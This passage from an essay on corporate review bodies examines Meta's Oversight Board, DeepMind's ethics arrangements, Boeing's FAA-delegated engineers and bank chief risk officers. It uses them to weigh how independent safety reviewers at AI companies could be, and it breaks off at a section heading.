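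The board's decision on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta has seven days to restore the post or take it down. It also looks for identical posts in a similar context and treats them the same way if it judges that it has the technical means.

The board usually attaches recommendations about the underlying rules or how Meta enforces them. Meta may also ask for a policy advisory opinion, which is broader advice on a difficult question. Neither binds Meta, which only has to respond publicly within 60 days.

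In 2023 the board ruled that Facebook had to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined. The video had already been online for months, whereas a suspension would have put Meta in conflict with his government.

Between 2020 and 2025 the board made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta carried out about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for advice a company is free to ignore, and Axon's ethics board never had a comparable one. But the percentage counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to the hate speech rules. Members who want their advice to succeed may also recommend what they expect Meta to accept. The 75 or so recommendations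 Meta did not carry out could easily include most of the expensive ones.

Meta's compliance with the board's rulings on individual posts is also weaker evidence for the trust than it seems. Meta gains almost nothing from keeping or deleting one post among billions, so V, the gain from an override in the earlier worked example, is close to zero. The board publishes its rulings, so q, the chance of exposure, is close to 1. Under those conditions, a company would comply even if its reviewers had much less protection.

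The Oversight Board's bylaws describe its rulings as binding, but the trust agreement, which takes precedence, is slightly softer and commits Meta only to an intention to follow them. The difference has mattered little so far, but if a ruling would cost Meta billions, its lawyers might be tempted to argue that the company doesn't have to comply.

### What the board may review

The Oversight Board's bylaws exclude some categories of content from review, including private messages, items for sale on Facebook's marketplace and everything on WhatsApp. Meta can also rule out a case because a decision to allow the post might expose the company to government action. Meta makes that judgment itself, but it must explain any refusal to the board.

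Meta also controls much of the evidence. It must give the board basic facts about a post and explain why it acted, but it may refuse requests for more if it decides the information is not reasonably necessary, or if there is a legal, technical or privacy objection. Some of those objections will be sound, but board members may still have to rely on Meta to find out how often it makes the same mistake.

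The Oversight Board can take 90 days to select a standard case and aims to decide it within another 90. An expedited procedure for emergencies takes up to 30 days, but Meta must refer the case or agree to expedite it. An appeal about an election post may therefore end long after the vote. A reviewer of AI models working at this pace could do little to stop a launch unless the company had to wait for the decision.

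Meta can also withdraw a request for the board's advice, as it did in May 2022 with a request about its content rules during Russia's war in Ukraine. The board called the withdrawal "disappointing". It can still take up related appeals from users, but it lost the chance to advise on the policy as a whole.

### The change of January 2025

The most important test of the board's reach came in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and replace them with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg said earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". CNA notes that many people saw the change as an attempt to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration.

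Meta did not ask the board for a policy advisory opinion before announcing the plan. The bylaws don't require it to, because only Meta can request one. Some members may have heard about the plan informally beforehand, but that would have given them no power over it.

The board first responded cautiously and welcomed the idea of revisiting fact-checking. It was much sharper in April 2025, in a group of rulings on posts about migrants, gender identity and riots in Britain. It said Meta had acted "hastily" and departed from its regular procedure, without publishing any assessment of the effect on human rights, and it recommended that Meta assess those effects and report on them. In the same rulings it let Meta keep up two disputed posts about transgender people, so its criticism of the procedure was not a demand to restore every rule Meta had relaxed.

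Meta carried out the board's rulings on the posts but did not restore its American fact-checking programme. By September 2026 the company was planning to test Community Notes in 16 South American countries, and the board could not stop the test. The board saw advantages for free expression but warned about the risks of dropping independent checks, according to a German news report, *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026).

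The board's binding power did not cover Zuckerberg's decision to change the rules, so he never had to override the board. It could then apply the new rules only to the posts that reached it.

The bylaws protect the board's existing powers quite well. Meta cannot remove an authority it has already granted unless two-thirds of the members and the individual managers agree. But that rule covers changes to the bylaws, so Meta can still change the content policies the board applies.

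### The cuts of 2026

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. According to its unnamed sources, Meta had already reduced funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. The staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

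The irrevocable trust did not prevent this, because it protects only money Meta has already paid in. If the 2024 commitment was a series of annual payments, Meta could reduce the later ones without taking anything out of the trust.

The cuts don't prove that Meta was punishing the board for its rebuke. Meta was looking for savings to pay for AI data centres, and it had been moving moderation work from people to automated systems. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) describes the news as the culmination of a year in which the company dismantled much of its moderation. The board had also made its own "targeted budget cuts" in 2024, before the rebuke, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. But a company that did want to punish its reviewers could give the same explanation, and the trustees would find it hard to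 disprove.

The $13 million followed on 28 May. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases and answering recommendations. He thanked Meta for its leadership. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* took the payment to mean that Meta had decided the project was worth keeping. This is too optimistic, since the new money runs only until 2028 and Platformer had reported that Meta might stop funding the board after that.

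The board's members have not become noticeably gentler. In October 2026 the board criticised Meta for removing content linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump and to a Brazilian election, while Meta blamed technical faults (Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). This was less than five months after the board received Meta's money. Most members have careers elsewhere, which makes it easier for them to criticise the company than for the staff who expected layoffs.

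One option under discussion in April was for the trust to leave Meta and create a body to do similar work for other platforms. The trust agreement allows this because the trust's purpose covers any online platform. A second paying company would make the reviewers less dependent on Meta, but only if it also agreed to obey their rulings. Reviewers with several customers might also compete to be the least troublesome, a familiar problem with auditors.

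### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they thought too dangerous for one company to control. Press reports at the time said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members.

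Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a 2015 board meeting that Elon Musk attended at the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX. A few months later, Musk helped found OpenAI to compete with Google. The board seems to have achieved little after that. Google had a fair reason to be wary, since outside reviewers need to see secret work and one of them had gone on to finance a competitor. Non-disclosure agreements like Axon's would not have stopped a member from starting a company.

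A second arrangement may have been stronger. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's magazine 1843 that DeepMind's founders and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought the company. According to his sources, the agreement gave control of any human-level AI that DeepMind might build to an ethics board that included the three founders. The agreement has never been public. If the description is right, the board's power would have begun only when DeepMind built such a system, and someone would have had to decide whether it had. Until then, Google could direct DeepMind's ordinary products as it liked.

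### The talks that ended in 2021

The founders also tried to change who controlled DeepMind. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman describes one version of the plan, in which DeepMind would have become what he calls a global interest company, with independent trustees in addition to the directors who managed the business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have stayed involved and helped fund it.

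DeepMind's proposal was more ambitious than Meta's trust because its trustees would have had a say in how a laboratory used its most valuable research, whereas Meta's reviewers rule on single posts. Alphabet would have continued to fund the laboratory while accepting that it might not be able to use the research it had paid for.

In May 2021 Olson, then at the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google had called off the talks. Hassabis had told staff the month before. Her sources said the founders had considered, among other ideas, a legal form normally used by nonprofit groups. They also said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Her sources were unnamed, and people who had wanted independence were probably more eager to talk than those who had refused it. Suleyman's book at least confirms that the founders sought a separate structure and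 did not get it.

The founders had most of their bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused to sell or gone to another buyer. They asked for the more ambitious form of independence afterwards, when they had little to offer in return. Google by then owned the shares and paid for the researchers and computers. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could still have resigned, and losing Hassabis would have hurt Google, but they would have left the research behind.

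Google's decision can reasonably be defended. Independent trustees could also have been wrong about safety, and shareholders would have borne the cost of their mistakes. A board chosen partly by DeepMind's founders might not have resisted the founders' own ambitions either. Even so, the 2021 arrangement left the review with executives of the company that stood to profit from the work.

### Google DeepMind's present councils

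In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis, who once sought independence from Google, runs the combined unit, Google DeepMind. It builds the Gemini models that Google puts into its products, so he is now responsible for some of Google's most important commercial launches.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI*, an April 2025 article by Google DeepMind, describes two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led DeepMind's responsibility work. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, studies the risks of very capable systems and recommends safeguards. The article describes both councils' roles as advisory.

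Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, comes closer to a veto. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework names the two councils and a compliance council elsewhere in Google as examples. A council that withheld approval could presumably hold up the release. But the wording lets Google choose which body decides, so executives who expected one council to object could take the plan to another. The framework also leaves open what happens if the councils disagree.

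The chairs are senior enough to get information quickly, and Legg has worried about dangerous AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry. But they are all Google employees, and none has protection from removal comparable to that of Meta's Oversight Board members. If Ibrahim's council refused a Gemini model, she would be delaying a product of the unit whose operations she runs, and Hassabis, who leads that unit, would have to explain the delay to Google's chief executive. Google has not announced that either council has refused a release.

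## Boeing's in-house certification engineers

Like the chairs of Google DeepMind's councils, more than 1,000 engineers and inspectors at Boeing review the products of the company that employs them. But when they check whether an aircraft meets the safety rules, they act for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). An engineer can refuse to approve a Boeing aircraft, and the managers who want to deliver it have no legal power to approve it themselves.

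Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then examined ODA closely, so there is a much fuller public record on Boeing's reviewers than on those at any AI company.

### Approval on the government's behalf

A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft follows the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) lets some of the manufacturer's own employees make that finding. These employees form an ODA unit, which approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects finished aircraft. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed for Congress in February 2024, explains that a unit member doing this work is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

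The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing's engineers. They know the company's aircraft better than any official could, and the agency has far too few staff to check everything itself. It has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so delegation is at least compatible with very safe flying.

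On the 737 MAX, however, the FAA delegated more work as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which reports on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. The FAA had meant to handle new and safety-critical designs itself, but the committee concluded that the agency had delegated some work it should have kept.

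### Who controlled the engineers before the crashes

Until 2009, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf at Boeing. Boeing paid the engineers on its staff, but they dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. One engineer later told the Seattle Times that they knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the same decisions the FAA would.

Under ODA, Boeing appointed, paid and managed its certification engineers, with little FAA involvement in choosing them. It had about 1,500 when it developed the MAX. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the engineers and the FAA's specialists. The FAA had wanted this because its specialists were receiving too many questions, but the change meant an engineer with a vague worry had no easy way to raise it with the regulator. A technical review that the FAA commissioned after the crashes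 found that Boeing's procedures allowed direct contact only on narrow technical points.

That review also counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, about one for every 62 Boeing representatives. Some of the 24 were new to the work. The office's engineers could not have known most of the people acting in the FAA's name.

The FAA could withdraw a representative's authority, but it rarely did so, and one case took more than three years. In the examples the House committee gives, the FAA acted against people who had done poor work or exceeded their powers. The threat of removal therefore discourages representatives from approving too much, but it doesn't protect them from Boeing when they refuse approval.

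Even the unit's heads had divided loyalties. The FAA investigated Boeing over a series of quality problems and found that employees meant to represent the regulator had represented the company instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA programme "will not advocate" for the company.

### A refusal over engine fires

Later in 2016, as Boeing hurried to get the MAX certified, managers wanted less demanding tests of the system that puts out fires around its new engines. A senior engineer who acted for the FAA objected. Gates and Baker (2019) report in *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* that he called a meeting of his unit's certification engineers that June, and they agreed with him.

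The managers rejected the engineers' position. They gave way only after a senior engineer from outside the MAX programme intervened, and then agreed to tests strict enough to satisfy the man who had objected. Gates and Baker attributed this account to two people familiar with the matter. They also reported that Boeing took the objector off the programme less than a month after his colleagues had backed him, before it had run the tests.

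The refusal led to stricter tests. Boeing may have had another reason to move the engineer, but his colleagues could easily conclude that it moved him for refusing successfully. In the earlier calculation of when a reviewer refuses, he had a good chance of winning (p) and a high risk of being punished for it (r). He was making the disputed decision for the FAA, yet nothing in the account suggests that the FAA helped him, and it was another engineer who broke the deadlock.

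Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, had no veto power. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted staff were bypassing procedures, and recommended a temporary halt to production. He got a meeting five weeks later, after sending another email. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept raising output, and Pierson retired early that August. A halt might not have prevented the crashes, since a design flaw played a large part in both. But managers could ignore Pierson without immediate consequences, while they had to negotiate with the engineer who objected to the fire tests.

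### The 2016 survey

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives about undue pressure. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. In one place the committee makes the stronger claim that the 39% "had experienced" undue pressure. "Perceived" is the safer reading, and the chairs of the committee and its aviation subcommittee, DeFazio and Larsen, used that word in a letter to colleagues.

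The true shares could be higher or lower, because engineers with a grievance may have been keener to answer, while those who feared retaliation had reason not to say so to their employer. Even so, 29% is worrying for people whose job is to bring bad news. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

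### What the FAA did not hear

The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes it did so repeatedly after a sensor sent false readings. The House committee found that on several occasions Boeing's representatives knew something important about MCAS and did not tell the FAA.

In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing feature. Boeing employees had worried that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But the same document says the name was for internal use, so the committee's reading is more convincing.

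In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, another representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Colleagues reviewed the question and found "No real requirement violation". They made small adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the concern. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". They did not report this and were not required to.

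These engineers could veto a design that broke a rule, but either their colleagues persuaded them that MCAS broke none or the question never came up. A narrow power to judge compliance can even make reviewers less useful, because it gives them a reason to drop concerns that do not fit a particular rule. The committee said the engineers had often raised their concerns inside Boeing. They had no duty to report those concerns to the FAA and no easy way to do so.

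The FAA also failed to use information it already had. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 without telling the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the change but did not tell the oversight office.

Some FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own experts. The committee's two examples concern the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection of another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure, such as pressure from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so the figure may not represent everyone. But a Boeing engineer who heard such complaints from FAA staff had less reason to expect support from the regulator.

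### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve new members of Boeing's ODA unit. This makes it harder for Boeing to fill the unit with unqualified or compliant people, although the FAA can still choose only from the candidates Boeing puts forward.

The Act also makes it unlawful for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's official work, for example through threats or harassment, and bars the company from stopping members from talking to the FAA. The protection for talking to the FAA could matter most in a case like MCAS, because an engineer can now raise a concern with the agency without first convincing a Boeing manager that it involves a breach of the rules.

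Allegations against Boeing had already shown why a ban on interference was necessary. The FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that other Boeing managers put undue pressure on unit members, or interfered with them, between September 2018 and May 2019. Both crashes happened during the second period, so if the allegation is right, the pressure continued even after the first one. The FAA announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle this case and a related one, and said the new Act would allow it to impose larger penalties.

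In 2019 Boeing set up a permanent safety committee of its board of directors and an online system called Speak Up, through which employees can report concerns confidentially. In 2021 it separated the management of the ODA unit from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person whom unit members could ask for help. The unit is now part of the safety office, whose head reports to the chief engineer.

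### Pay and furlough ranking

The Act also required an outside review of how well these arrangements worked. The review panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and studied seven surveys. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel found that the 2021 reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, particularly in salary decisions and in furlough ranking, which affects who loses work when the company cuts back. A manager can use either to retaliate without threatening anyone. An engineer who refuses an approval in March may get a slightly smaller raise in December, and the manager can usually give another reason for it. A ban on interference works best against overt pressure, such as shouting at an engineer or putting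 a threat in an email.

Although the organisation chart had changed, some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little contact with their new ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. In the annual audit of an engineer's work for the FAA, Boeing involved the company supervisor who controlled that engineer's pay and career. Some unit members told the panel that, after concerns about interference came up, their managers had treated them differently or given them work they had not asked for.

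The channels for complaints had similar faults. Managers who decided salaries and promotions might also have to investigate safety reports from their own part of the company. Employees doubted that Speak Up would keep their names secret, and most preferred to tell their managers about a problem, which works well with a good manager but doesn't help when the manager is causing the problem.

The panel collected examples of retaliation but did not measure how often it happened. When the panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its protections were working, Boeing produced none. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said that it was fighting retaliation cases "on a regular basis" and accused Boeing of withholding information in one that involved the ODA process. The union is not neutral, because it is in a dispute with Boeing, but its complaint is consistent with what the panel heard.

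Little of executives' pay depended on safety. The panel calculated that product safety determined about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus. Boeing's long-term incentive scheme also required executives to complete safety training, which is easy to do. In 2020 the board had given itself the power to take back bonuses, which could cost an executive far more, but only after serious safety violations.

In perhaps the most troubling finding, FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An engineer who withstands pressure from everyone at Boeing can therefore still be overruled if Boeing persuades a senior FAA official. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding disputed questions. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations,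 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in a short public statement titled *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Pressure to meet a delivery date

The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing in September 2025 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said it had found hundreds of breaches of the quality system at Boeing's 737 factory and at a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. A panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight during that period, on 5 January 2024.

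In one case, the FAA alleged that a member of the ODA unit had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards, and that a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to sign off on it anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA did not say whether the member signed off.

Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). The plan came after most of the period in question, so it offers little evidence about that incident. However, the ban on interference and the reorganised ODA unit had both been in place for at least two years, and neither stopped the employee from trying to interfere.

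The company probably had little to gain from that one signature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline would pay $30 million on delivery and Boeing borrows at 6% a year. A month's delay would then cost Boeing about $150,000 in interest, plus perhaps some compensation to the airline. The employee applying the pressure may have cared more about a personal target than about Boeing's finances. If so, fining the company is a poor deterrent, because that employee doesn't pay the fine.

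For Boeing as a whole, $3.1 million is a trivial sum. The House committee puts the company's 2018 gross profit at nearly $20 billion, a rate at which it would earn $3.1 million in less than an hour and a half. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority. Its more serious threat is to ground aircraft, as it did with the 787 for three and a half months in 2013, but it is unlikely to do that over one manager's bullying of an engineer.

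### An authority outside the company

Boeing's engineers at least act on behalf of an outside authority, the FAA, which review bodies at AI companies mostly do not. Their power to refuse comes from federal law, so a Boeing executive who dislikes a refusal cannot abolish that power by changing company policy. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to end its pledge to pause just by changing its own policy.

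The regulator also gives an engineer a respectable reason to refuse. Telling a manager "The FAA would not accept this" is easier than saying "I don't think we should do this", and it seems less disloyal. Aviation's detailed technical rules also help, because an engineer can name the requirement that a part fails to meet, while a member of OpenAI's safety committee often has to argue about how much risk is acceptable. The MCAS case is a warning, though, that detailed rules can also make engineers overlook a danger the rules do not mention.

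OpenAI's committee most resembles the Boeing arrangement because the company made promises to two attorneys general, but the committee's members act for the OpenAI Foundation and no official approves them. An AI company's employee may be able to report a danger to a public official, but that official has not appointed the employee to review the model and may not have engineers who can judge the complaint.

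When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA was short of staff and too close to the company, which limited its use as an outside authority. Members of Boeing's certification unit who found fault with the plane could appeal to the FAA, but Boeing managers still decided their pay and promotion. Boeing's engineers also have nothing like the rules that protect some banks' risk officers from dismissal.

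## Chief risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer is the executive who tracks the risks a whole bank faces, such as loans that customers may not repay and trades that may lose money. The officer oversees limits on how much risk each part of the bank may take, and objects when a profitable deal would exceed them. The bank also pays the officer's salary, so the job resembles that of a reviewer at an AI company who may have to oppose a launch.

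A bank's chief risk officer usually lacks veto power. A consultant told Banking Dive that the officer must sometimes disagree with everyone else in the executive suite, and added, "Are you always going to win? No." Officers also work closely with the people they check, and some spend up to 56% of their time with the executive team and the board, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). This lets them hear about plans early, but they may also come to see themselves as part of the team that makes the plans.

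Dozens of banks have a chief risk officer, and listed banks publish a good deal about their executives and losses, so researchers can compare many banks statistically. There are too few AI companies to do the same with them. The results of the bank studies seem at first to contradict each other.

### Rank and pay

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) has the most encouraging results. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed banking groups that held 78% of US banking system assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each group's risk management was.

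The index has six parts. Four cover whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether the officer ranks as an executive, whether the officer is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. A statistical method weights the six parts so that their combined score captures as much of the variation among banks as possible.

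They compared the index with tail risk, which they measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5% of trading days each year, about 12 days. The average bank's shares lost 4.7% on such a day.

Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better profits. Tail risk was about 11% lower when the index was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself across the years 1995 to 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would reduce the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to 4.1%. That reduction is useful but too small to save a bank that had made terrible loans.

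Most of the pay figures are estimates. American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of the observations. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive, or used the finance chief's pay if the bank had no risk officer. They argue that this makes a link between the officer's pay and lower risk harder to find, because the true pay was probably lower. Even so, the study provides little evidence about the exact pay ratio that makes an officer influential.

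High pay may show colleagues that they have to take the chief risk officer seriously, but it also gives the officer more to lose. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) reports that Bank of America paid its chief risk officer, Bruce Thompson, $11.4 million in 2010, more than any other executive at the bank, and made him chief financial officer the next year. An officer who hopes for such a promotion has a reason to avoid becoming known for blocking deals.

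It is also unclear whether a narrow pay gap at the top makes a bank safer. In *Does managerial pay disparity influence BHC default risk?*, Ali, Iqbal and colleagues studied 198 US banking groups from 1992 to 2018 and found that default risk was lower where the chief executive earned much more than the other executives and employees. They did not study risk officers in particular, and the two results can both be right because a risk officer can earn more than the other managers but still far less than the chief executive.

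A more serious problem is that cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 banks are cautious and 50 are aggressive. Each year 5% of the cautious banks suffer a large loss, and so do 15% of the aggressive ones, whatever their risk officers do. If 40 of the cautious banks have powerful officers but only 10 of the aggressive ones do, the loss rate among banks with powerful officers is

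(40 × 5% + 10 × 15%) / 50 = 7%.

Among the other 50 banks it is 13%, so powerful officers would seem to cut losses nearly in half even though they had no effect.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant level of caution. This method cannot fully rule out that a bank became more cautious after a scare, and so cut its risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year. After further tests, they concluded that such changes in caution were unlikely to explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that these changes are very hard to separate from the risk officer's influence.

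Their evidence suggests that a bank's character strongly affects its risk management. Banks that did especially badly when Russia defaulted in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks of similar size, and they did not strengthen it any faster. Banks with long-serving chief executives also tended to have weaker risk management. The companies that most need a strong reviewer may therefore be the least likely to appoint one voluntarily.

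### The board or the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the performance of up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

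The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, made no clear difference or were associated with worse results. This suggests that banks with direct reporting did not do better simply because they were better governed in general. An independent board may not be much use if everything it hears about risk has passed through the chief executive first, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

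But Aebi and colleagues measured performance in a single crisis, and banks had chosen their own reporting lines. A chief executive who is willing to let the risk officer speak to directors privately probably has less to hide, and may have run a safer bank under any arrangement. Good returns during a crash also don't prove that a bank made good decisions about risk. A bank that had never lent much against houses would have come through 2008 well, whoever its risk officer reported to.

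### Officers who encouraged risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found much less reassuring results when they studied the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. Banks with a chief risk officer held substantially more of the newer and riskier kinds, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but did not hold more of the older, safer kinds, such as futures.

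Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. One is that risk managers had changed their idea of the job. In the booming 1990s, executives worried less about disasters, so risk managers had to show that they were still worth paying. They began to present themselves as people who could increase profits for a given amount of risk. "This new agenda was incompatible with reducing risk," Pernell told the University of Toronto. These experts already regarded derivatives as the right tool by the time banks promoted them to the executive team.

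A reviewer can adopt the executives' aims without any threat or bribe. Mikes, in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, describes conflicting demands on risk officers. Regulators want them to enforce compliance, while corporate governance guidelines also urge them to be partners to the business. Being a partner has advantages, because traders are more willing to bring a problem to someone who may help them solve it. But a risk officer who acts as a partner may always look for a way to do the deal.

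Dobbin's other explanation, in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), draws on "moral licensing", the idea that people who have done something responsible feel freer to take liberties afterwards. Once a bank has put someone in charge of risk, other managers may watch their own risks less carefully because they expect the officer to catch any mistakes. An officer who catches only some of them could then leave the bank worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traders normally avoid 80 of 100 dangerous trades and make the other 20. If they relax after the appointment and avoid only 50, an officer who stops half of the rest lets 25 through.

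This is a plausible danger at an AI company too, where engineers may test a model less thoroughly because a safety committee will review it later. The bank study found that banks with a risk officer held more of certain derivatives, but it didn't measure whether traders had become less careful. The banks may instead have hired risk officers because they already planned to expand in derivatives and needed someone to manage them. Consistent with this explanation, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management.

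Derivative holdings are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a bank can use a swap either to bet on interest rates or to protect itself against them. Nor does appointing a chief risk officer inevitably lead to reckless trading. Pernell acknowledges that many Canadian banks appointed one before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble. She suggests that their officers may have had different aims, or that chief executives and large investors may have controlled them better.

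### Banks that had to create the post

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to rules that required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had both. Others had to add them by 2015 whether or not they had become more cautious, which made the change closer to an experiment.

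Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used this difference to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. They took the change in risk at banks that the law forced to create the post, and subtracted the change at banks that were subject to the law but already had an officer. If risk fell by 20% in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of the new officers would be zero.

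They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. For the chief risk officer requirement, they used banks with assets between $20 billion and $80 billion. A bank with $45 billion is probably much like one with $55 billion, but only the larger one had to appoint an officer.

Neither method showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer made a bank safer, and one produced weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but the new posts did not explain the fall. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also found no evidence of a causal effect.

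This is the best test of whether creating the post helps, because the banks did not choose it freely. It isn't conclusive, because only some of the 94 banks were near a threshold or had to make a change, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, including compulsory tests of how banks would cope with a crisis, came in at the same time and may have affected the two groups differently.

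Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues also found, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable because banks make money by taking risks, and a well-informed committee may help a bank take the risks it intends to and avoid the ones it has not noticed. By that standard, a risk officer can do an excellent job at a bank that remains dangerous, and a safety committee could do the same at an AI company whose directors have decided to accept a large risk.

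### Reconciling the studies

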